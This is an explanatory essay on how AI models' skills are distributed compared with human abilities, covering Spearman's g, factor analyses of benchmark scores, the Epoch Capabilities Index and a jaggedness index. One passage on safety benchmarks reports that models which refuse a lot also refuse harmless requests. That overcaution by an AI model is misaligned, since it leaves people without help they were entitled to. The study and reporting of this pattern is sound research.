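# How the skills of AI are distributed compared with human skills, and what this means for the spread of AI capability

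## What it means for skills to be distributed differently in people and machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and people can differ both in how well they perform and in which skills go together. A person who is very good at mathematics can usually also read, count and follow instructions. An AI system's skill profile, meaning the pattern of its performance across many different tasks, may instead combine expert results with mistakes that few adults would make. Psychologists have studied human skill profiles for more than a century. The comparison with machines is much newer, and economists care about it because the price of a skill depends partly on how few people have it.

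Two announcements from November 2026 show this contrast clearly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Claude, the company's AI model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. On 24 November, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) presented an exam of 544 questions that people find easy in *Humanity’s First Exam*, and publicly released about a fifth of them. One of the released questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam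 rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong.

This pairing needs some care because Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so it collects known weak spots and isn't a fair sample of easy tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and close variants of the same question. We also can't infer anything from the mug question about the particular model Alpöge used. Still, we would take for granted that a human mathematician of that rank can count mugs reliably.

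Are skills distributed differently in AI than in people, or do people just remember AI's strange mistakes? If the distribution does differ, do skills that used to be rare become easy to obtain? To answer the first question, we need a clear account of how skills are distributed in people.

### The human pattern

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in their school subjects, in music, and in telling two nearly identical notes apart. He expressed the agreement between each pair of rankings as a correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when boys who rank high on one tend to rank low on the other.

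| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. The sample was tiny (33 boys, 22 of whom took music lessons), but later researchers have found the same pattern in many other sets of tests. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across the people who take them, and researchers call this pattern the positive manifold.

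Spearman also noticed that the correlations fall off in a nearly regular order, with Classics correlating most strongly with everything else. A single common factor would produce that order. In this model, with all scores on the same scale, a person's score on test *j* equals λⱼ × *g* plus something specific to that test. *g* is the person's standing on the common factor, and λⱼ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The correlation between tests *j* and *k* is then λⱼ × λₖ. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 correlate at 0.4. The higher a test's loading, the more strongly it correlates with all the others.

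This dimension is the general factor, which psychologists call *g* in people. It typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance (the standard measure of how much people's scores differ) in a battery of intelligence tests (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*). So about half of the variance in scores comes from something other than *g*. The factor depends little on which tests are chosen. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites work in which independently constructed batteries yielded general factors that correlated with each other above 0.95.

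Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is the usual map of human abilities, including the half outside *g*. It has three layers. The top layer is *g*. The middle layer holds broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned), working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom layer holds narrow abilities, such as associative memory or knowledge of words. The number of abilities varies by version. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* (2025) gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Giftedness* (2026) describes an update with 16 broad ones.

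The three men never agreed on one theory. McGrew (2023), who worked with both Carroll and Horn, recalls in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the joint label in 1999 for the convenience of people building tests. Carroll thought *g* might reflect something biological, while Horn thought it was a statistical abstraction and wanted no such factor at the top. Whoever was right about *g*, the theory offers a ready-made list of abilities for profiling a mind, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used it to profile machines in *A Definition of AGI*. They gave GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

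### Why a general factor need not be a single cause

*g* may be a quantity of something in the head, but the statistics do not require it to be. As *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains, the common factor in the readings of many cheap thermometers is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many numbers that move together, but it causes none of them. *g* could be like either the temperature or the index.

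In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed an index-like account called the sampling theory. On this view the mind has a great many small elements, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same bonds. If the bonds are independent and every test draws on a random half of them, any two tests will correlate at about 0.5, even though the model includes no general ability.

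Mutualism, the theory that van der Maas and colleagues developed, puts the cause in childhood and adolescence. Abilities help each other grow: a larger vocabulary makes reasoning easier, and better reasoning makes new words easier to learn. Their model describes the growth of ability *x*ᵢ as

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is a growth rate, *K*ᵢ is the limit that genes and environment set for that ability, and *M*ᵢⱼ is the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. The limits for different abilities are uncorrelated, so nothing general goes in. Positive correlations come out anyway. There is some direct evidence for the mechanism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017) covers 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart.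 Those with better vocabulary gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary.

After a century of research, researchers still don't agree on what causes *g*. Critics of sampling theory point out that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, which is hard to explain if tests all draw on a shared pool. Critics of mutualism say that *g* looks stable from the age of three, before the abilities have had much time to strengthen each other, though its defenders dispute the premise. Correlations between tests can't settle the question on their own, because a mutualism model with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict exactly the same correlations.

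This dispute matters less for the comparison with machines than it might seem. The competing explanations, which are a shared resource in the brain, overlapping processes, and abilities that develop together, all concern human minds and human development. AI systems are built and trained differently, so whichever explanation is right, their skills need not be distributed like a human's.

### Correlation, profile and level

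Much confusion about "general" AI comes from failing to distinguish between the correlation between tests across a population, the profile of one individual, and the level of performance. Krakauer points out that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities something has. Researchers on human intelligence make a related mistake. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (2019) describes how the theory of general intelligence treats *g*, a statistic about differences between people, as something at work inside each person.

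Scores on two tests can be strongly correlated across AI models even when each model's skills are very uneven by human standards. In an invented example, three models score 50, 70 and 90 on a mathematics test, and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of counting objects in pictures. The correlation between the tests is 1. Now suppose that ordinary adults average 20 on the mathematics test and 95 on the picture test. Every model, including the best, then has a very uneven profile compared with people. The correlation doesn't reflect this because it uses only each score's distance from the models' average on that test. It leaves out the averages themselves, 70 and 20, which are what differ so much from the human pattern.

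Among people, the correlation between tests limits how uneven profiles are, since the average person is average on every test. If scores are measured in standard deviations from the human mean and the tests correlate at *r* on average, the expected variance of one person's scores around their own average is 1 − *r*. With *r* at 0.5, a typical person's scores scatter by about 0.7 of a standard deviation, so human profiles are uneven too. In Spearman's school the best musician was "far from standing high intellectually", and Spearman saw no contradiction, because a correlation is only a tendency. Savants, people with a disability who have a skill far above their general level, are a more extreme case.

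Jaggedness is how unevenly an AI system performs across tasks when each result is compared with human performance on the same task. Measuring it takes a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models, and a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on that benchmark. The choice of group matters a great deal because a model can score far above average adults and below experts on the same questions. The size of the group also matters. SimpleBench, a benchmark of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine participants. Its website once stated that this was higher than every model's score, including Claude Fable's 81.9%, but that sentence is now crossed out. With only nine participants, a gap of under two points was weak evidence that people did better than the model.

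### Why a hard exam stands in for easier work

Schools and employers constantly rely on the human pattern. They cannot test a candidate on everything, so they test something demanding and assume the candidate can do the rest. Spearman saw this use for the theory at once. Critics of public examinations objected that high marks in Greek syntax did not show that a man could command troops or administer a province. Spearman proposed measuring how closely each examination tracks general intelligence, then weighing general intelligence against whatever else the post needs. Later research partly supports this approach. Conway and colleagues list academic achievement, job performance and income among the things that *g* predicts.

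Employers can use one skill to predict another when the two are correlated. Suppose two skills correlate at 0.5 and their scores are normally distributed. A candidate two standard deviations above the mean on one skill, roughly the top 2%, has about a one-in-eight chance of being below average on the other, compared with one in two if the skills were unrelated. Employers also rely on the fact that people learn easy things before hard ones. For example, someone who passes a calculus exam can count, so examiners don't test for it.

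Neither inference carries over to a machine automatically. The one-in-eight figure applies to a person drawn from the population in which the correlation was measured, which does not include AI models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell adds in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that tests for humans rely on assumptions, such as that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. When that assumption is false, a bar exam result may mean something different. Moravec's paradox, the old observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines, is a reason to doubt that machines acquire skills in the same easy-to-hard order as people.

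Conway and colleagues' theory of human test scores suggests how a very capable system could fail a simple question. In their model, a test item can draw on several domains, such as spatial and verbal processing, and strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. The mug question seems to be such an item, because a model that misses the steam will get the count wrong however well it handles prime numbers. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers on their exam were in visual perception.

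AI models may have a positive manifold of their own, in which case a model's good result on one test would help predict its results on others. But the correlation would have to be measured across a population of models, and it would not show how models compare with people on each test.

A task is a single piece of work with a recognisable result, such as writing a function or checking an invoice. A job is a bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. An employer can hire someone based on an exam that covers only some of these tasks, because people who do well on them tend to do well on the others. A machine's skills may not be correlated in the same way, so each task may need to be checked separately.

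### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The term dates from 2023, when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied management consultants who used AI and described a "jagged technological frontier". They meant that AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally difficult. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher of OpenAI, applied the word to the systems themselves, writing of "jagged intelligence". He wrote that some things worked extremely well by human standards and some failed catastrophically, "and it’s not always obvious which is which". *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) quotes the post along with Karpathy's contrast to the human brain, in which knowledge and problem-solving abilities are "all highly correlated" and improve together from birth to adulthood. Karpathy is describing the positive manifold, but he somewhat overstates it, because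 much of the variation between people lies outside *g*.

By April 2026, when Metz's article appeared, the term was in wide use among people who build AI and people who analyse its effects. Metz gave the example of Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, who told several chatbots that a car had to go to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They recommended walking. But Metz also reported that many of the weaknesses Karpathy and others had pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 were already gone, and the economist Alex Imas said that "the valleys in the technology are closing".

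## How far AI models' scores on different tests rise and fall together

AI models' scores on different tests also correlate positively (a "positive manifold"), and in most studies more strongly than people's scores do. A model that beats another at graduate-level science questions will probably beat it at programming too. Researchers found this by applying Spearman's method to AI models and benchmarks instead of schoolboys and school subjects. But a collection of AI models is an unusual population, because its members span several years of fast progress, many of them learned from the same text, and their developers knew most of the tests in advance.

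### From a table of scores to one factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The researcher standardises each column by subtracting the models' average score on that benchmark and dividing by the standard deviation, so each entry shows how far a model scored above or below the average. The researcher then computes the correlation between every pair of columns.

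Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each standardised column has a variance of 1, so with *K* benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to *K*, and the first component's share of the total variance is the first eigenvalue divided by *K*.

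The share is easy to work out when all *K* tests correlate with each other at the same positive value *r*. Every test then gets the same weight, 1/√*K*. The variance of the weighted sum is 1/*K* times the total of all the entries in the correlation table, which has *K* ones on its diagonal and *K*(*K* − 1) copies of *r* elsewhere. That comes to 1 + (*K* − 1)*r*, so

share of the first component = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*

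If every pair of tests in a set of ten correlates at 0.4, the first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.4)/10, or 46%, of the variance in scores, which is about the human level. With five tests that correlate at 0.875, it explains (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5, or 90%.

These percentages are easy to misread because they depend partly on the number of tests. With four tests, the first component explains 25% of the variance even if the tests are completely unrelated. If the tests correlate at *r* = 0.4, it explains 55% with four tests but only about 42% with forty.

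Factor analysis starts from the same correlations but splits each test's variance into a part shared with the other tests and a part specific to that test, which includes measurement error. The factors describe only the shared part. With a single factor, this is Spearman's model. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, prefer factor analysis to principal component analysis because one erratic benchmark can dominate a component. On the same data, a factor usually accounts for less of the total variance than the matching component.

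Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the factor accounts for more variance than a single test does. Horn's parallel analysis is stricter. It generates many tables of random scores, each the same size as the real table, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the random eigenvalues at the same rank. This matters most in small samples, where chance alone can produce a large first eigenvalue.

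### How strong the common factor is

The largest of these studies is by Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took scores from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and cut 3,862 models down to 591 by removing near-copies. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. All 66 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for typical human test batteries. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. (The formula gives 75% for twelve tests at 0.73. Their figure is lower partly because they fitted a factor model, with a second factor for knowledge and reading.)

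Part of the gap between models and people comes from measurement. People get tired and distracted, and they can't sit through thousands of questions, so their scores are noisier, which lowers the correlations between tests. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, and the median for their model tests at 0.97. Using 0.8 for people, correcting for noise raises a human correlation of 0.475 to about 0.59 and the models' 0.73 to about 0.75, so much of the gap remains. The model tests also covered a narrow range of skills, with no spatial tests, which probably explains some more of the gap. But even the verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, a standard set of human intelligence tests,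 correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60, still below the models' 0.73.

Three analyses of newer models also found one dominant dimension in test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. The third analysis is *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

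| Study | Models | Tests | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% (first component) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (first component) |
| Epoch AI | models with at least 8 scores | benchmarks created since 2023 | about 50% (first component) |

Zhu's sample is the most recent, from July 2026. Zhu counts configurations because one model can appear several times with different settings for how long it reasons.

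Epoch AI's lower figure probably reflects its more varied set of tests, which included questions about videos and tasks that involve operating a computer. Most models also lacked scores on most of the tests, so the author filled the gaps with estimates based on the five most similar models. Epoch AI avoided that problem in a later analysis by using only benchmarks that each had at least five models in common with every other benchmark. In that analysis, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different categories. A model's rank on a coding test therefore typically predicts its rank on a mathematics test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test.

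### What the first factor leaves out

Epoch AI's second component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of AI agents, such as operating a computer or playing the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights to video questions, a visual physics test and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The author interpreted a high score as describing a model that was good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI's, so the author named the component "Claudiness" and took it as slight evidence that developers have to work on different skills separately.

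Claudiness describes models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may not fit the same pattern.

Other researchers have found several factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three across 29 models and 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension, and core language modelling, which is close to the skill of predicting text. Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60 models and 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgment, and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had quite different scores on the eight factors.

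These results conflict less with a dominant general factor than they seem to. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and kept enough factors to cover 85% of the variance, which usually yields more factors than parallel analysis. They also assumed that the factors were uncorrelated. This spreads whatever all the tests have in common across several factors, so a general factor can't appear as a single factor. Zhu let the factors correlate, and in a three-factor analysis, two of the three correlations between factors were 0.67 and 0.72.

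Zhu also examined whether a single score is enough for practical purposes. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitated paid professional work or the use of software tools. Under the rule fixed in advance, these four did not form a factor of their own. Zhu hid one of the four at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance, and three factors accounted for 81%. The average did better than the three factors with another family of prediction methods, but those methods predicted less well overall. Someone choosing between models would lose a little information by looking only at the average.

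The choice of tests matters more than the choice of method. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, which measure behaviour such as refusing harmful requests. One factor explained only 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77%. How strictly a model refuses was almost unrelated to the factor behind two other benchmarks, one of which tests truthfulness. One benchmark correlated negatively with related benchmarks, because models that refuse a lot also refuse harmless requests. These differences largely reflect behaviour rather than ability, so they don't contradict the other studies. They do show that the positive manifold found across tests of AI models' ability doesn't extend to everything a benchmark can measure.

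### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, it makes sense to give each model a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with item response theory, which, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula:

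predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. Fitting finds the values that together best match all the known scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If α were 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty would score 73%, and one twenty points above would score 88%. Two models that never took the same test can be compared as long as other models' scores link the tests they took.

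Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of tasks models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

Epoch AI's general index assumes that a single dimension of ability underlies a model's test scores, without testing this, so a specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its field. Separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity partly make up for this. For example, a model that scores 160 on the mathematics version and 155 on the general index does better on mathematics tests than its general score would suggest. But these versions can't show whether AI is improving faster in mathematics than in software engineering,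 because Epoch AI rescales each one to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

### Newer, larger and related models

When a study includes AI models released years apart, their scores on different tests correlate strongly because newer models do better at almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of a benchmark with results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two tests would rank models that far apart in the same order. Similarly, if a psychologist tested children aged six to sixteen and ignored their ages, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three.

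Two studies removed the effect of release date by analyzing only how far each model scored above or below the trend for its date. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's, the first of three factors fell from 74.5% to 59.6% of the variance the tests shared, but the uncertainty interval for that drop is wide and includes no drop. So release date probably inflates the common factor, but the factor remains after the effect of date is removed.

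Size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argued that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between scores on 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns also built a statistical model in which size feeds into several abilities, and the dominant factor split into two of similar weight. But it split in almost the same way in a version that left out size and kept only the curved relationship between ability and score, so the curve seems to have caused the split.

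Newer and larger models are more capable, so adjusting for date or size removes real differences along with unwanted variation. Neither adjustment therefore gives a single true measure of the factor's strength. The adjusted figures are most useful to a buyer choosing between models of about the same age. For that buyer, a model's lead on one test predicts its other abilities less well than the raw correlations suggest.

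Developers often build new models by further training an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The new models tend to inherit the original's strengths and weaknesses, so their scores aren't independent. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, which covers more than 1,500 models, treats the shared base model as a common cause that the analysis must control for. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of their original models for a related reason. Even models that don't share a base model learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could give them similar strengths and weaknesses.

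Laboratories also choose what to improve, and they know which benchmarks the public watches. When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table of nineteen benchmarks on which the model led. A company that works through such a list will raise all the scores on it, and those scores will correlate across models even if the underlying skills are unrelated. Human test-takers don't usually prepare for every subtest of an intelligence test at once.

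Old tests distort the correlations in the opposite direction. Once all the leading models score 95% or more on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so its correlations with other tests shrink. Researchers then replace it with a harder one, so a study of 2026 models rarely uses the same set of tests as a study of 2023 models. This makes it hard to tell whether the general factor itself has changed.

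### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that AI models are becoming more specialised and that their abilities are spreading over more dimensions. In April 2026 Krakauer divided models into periods and analysed each period separately, using two benchmarks of mathematics, one of programming and one of general knowledge. From March 2023 to March 2024, when laboratories were mostly building larger versions of the same design, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores. From September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear, it accounted for 64%.

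The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that *n* models can reveal at most *n* − 1 dimensions, so four models could show at most three, even if more exist. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample of four is too small for parallel analysis and calls the result descriptive. In Krakauer's own random tables, which have seven models and four tests, shuffled scores produce a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. This should happen more often with only four models. The 64% is therefore weak evidence of a decline or of anything else.

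A better comparison uses five benchmarks and seven models in each period. The first component's share was 92% in the period to March 2024 and 77% from April to September 2024. Some of this drop could come from the different lengths of the periods, although Krakauer says that release dates can't explain it because models within a period are so close in age. The earlier period lasted thirteen months and the later one six, so general progress had about twice as long to push all the scores up together. Scores were rising quickly, by about 34 percentage points a year in this sample on MATH, one of the benchmarks. With only seven models in each period, one unusual model can also change the result a lot.

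Krakauer also reports signs of trade-offs between skills. After the first component was removed from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between the leftover scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as models gaining one ability at the expense of another, but arithmetic gives almost the same average without any trade-off. Because the five tests had nearly equal weights, each model's leftover scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own level on one test has to be below it on others. If the leftovers vary equally, their correlations average −1/(*K* − 1) for *K* tests, which is −0.25 for five. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. The leftovers of the two hardest tests, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, correlated at 0.59, and those of school arithmetic and programming at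 0.53.

When Krakauer pooled the models and added them in order of release, the first component always explained at least 90% of the variance on the four benchmarks, although early models dominate such a pool. No second component passed in any sample large enough for parallel analysis. Zhu's data from July 2026 are a useful check because they come almost two years after the supposed break. The first component explained 79% of the variance over twelve tests, which the formula converts to an average correlation of about 0.78. Krakauer's 92% over four tests converts to about 0.89. The general factor may have weakened somewhat since 2023, although the tests are different. The newer data give no sign of it breaking up, since the second eigenvalue was 0.91, well short of the 1.57 that parallel analysis required.

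### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac were careful about what to call their factor. They chose "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or achievement. By intelligence they meant, roughly, the capacity to solve problems that are new to the solver. Achievement is what someone has already learned to do. A student who has studied for every exam will do well in all of them, and a class in which some students studied and others did not will produce a positive manifold whatever their ability to handle something new. (Krakauer cites the two as having decided for achievement, but they wrote that the matter "remains to be determined".)

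Their data could not settle this, because most of the 12 tests drew on school or university knowledge. The test that depended most on the general factor combined algebra, statistics and econometrics. None of the tests used matrix puzzles, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a grid of patterns. Psychologists consider these puzzles among the best measures of reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and scores on them correlate strongly with *g* in people.

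Haznitrama and colleagues gave such puzzles to ten AI models. The models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on eleven standard benchmarks. We would expect this if the general factor were mostly achievement, but it could also mean that some models that reason well are poor at interpreting images. Ten models are too few to decide between these explanations.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed a stricter test in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy!. Experts on human intelligence would write a new set of tests, and the computer would have to take them without help prepared specifically for them. Today's models come closer to meeting this condition than Watson did, because their developers didn't build them for one quiz. But developers train them on so much text that it is hard to say which problems are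 new to them. Epoch AI has the same difficulty. It could check whether an unusual new benchmark follows the general factor, but nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for a model.

### Models compared only with models

As in the invented example of the mathematics and picture tests, these correlations don't depend on how the models' average scores compare with people's. In the extreme case, every model scores zero on a task that people find trivial. Because the scores don't vary, they can't be correlated with scores on other tests. Researchers then have to drop the test, so the general factor doesn't reflect the failure.

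Haznitrama and colleagues found a strong correlation between models' scores on different tests, even though the models' pattern of difficulty was unlike that of humans. They gave ten models and small groups of people three kinds of test from neuropsychology: matrix puzzles, a card-sorting game with a hidden rule that changes, and a game in which the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes without opening any box needlessly. Models with higher average scores on the standard benchmarks also tended to do better overall on these tests, with a correlation of 0.86.

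In the box game, the eleven human players averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so most of their difficulty was in remembering. The models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 from pictures alone and 0.99 when a text description came with them, although the text added no information. When two people were compared on how hard they found each condition, the correlation was typically 0.79. The correlation with people was similar for GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79), but close to zero or negative for the other eight models.

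## AI's strengths and weaknesses measured against people's

Comparing an AI model's scores with people's shows how unusual its mix of skills would be in a person. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations above the human average on a science exam, and 3, 2 and 1 standard deviations below it on visual puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, but each model scores four standard deviations higher on the exam than on the puzzles. If the two tests correlate at 0.5 among people and scores are normally distributed, only about one person in 16,000 has a gap that wide in either direction.

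The best of these models scores two standard deviations higher than the worst on both tests, but its profile is no closer to a human one. A model's profile gets closer to a human one only if its weak skill improves faster than its strong one, and researchers need to include human scores in the calculation to see whether that happens.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a way to do this at Google DeepMind. They first convert the model's score on each task *i* into a z-score, which is its distance from the human average in human standard deviations:

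*z*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the human standard deviation. They then clip each z-score, so that anything above a limit *C* counts as *C* and anything below −*C* counts as −*C*. This stops one extreme result from dominating. They suggest 3 as a possible limit. The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across the *N* tasks:

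*J* = √( (1/*N*) Σ (*z*ᵢ − *z̄*)² )

where *z̄* is the model's average z-score. A model that is equally far above people on every task has an index of 0, and so does a model that is equally far below them. The highest possible value is *C*, for a model at the upper limit on half the tasks and at the lower limit on the rest. All three models in the invented example have an index of 2.

Morris and colleagues worked through an example using two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics competition for strong American school students. In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver works out the hidden rule that changes coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

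| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) |
| Average *z* | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the two z-scores. That is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (half of 1.99 − (−1.02)) and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro (half of 2.29 − 0.47). Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, but it scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher on the puzzles and only 0.3 higher in mathematics, so its profile is smoother than Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

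On these two tests, Gemini 3 Pro's index of 0.91 was unusual for a person but not extremely so. An index of 0 describes the average of a whole population, and most individuals are less even than that. If the two tests correlate at 0.5 among people, the gap between one person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1, which makes an index of about 0.5 typical. About one person in 14 would then be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 380 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

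### How the choice of tasks and people changes the index

That calculation assumes the same population took both tests, which isn't true here. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as an expert one, and students qualify for AIME by doing well in earlier contests. Ordinary adults would get very few questions right. Measured against them, both models would surely reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and the indices would rise to about 2.01 and 1.26.

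The list of tasks matters as much. If the list had eight mathematics tests like AIME and one set of puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro's index would be about 0.95 instead of 1.50, without any change in the model. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of human cognitive abilities, lists of practical skills, and lists of the things people use AI for. A list of cognitive abilities is manageable, with perhaps ten to twenty entries, but it may leave out skills that only machines have. Lists of practical skills are closer to what a buyer wants to know, but they can be enormous, and the European Commission's list of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries.

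Tests also have a maximum score. A model that answered every question correctly would have a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1, because people's scores are distributed differently on the two tests. Its index would be 0.47, so it would appear about as uneven as a typical person despite making no mistakes.

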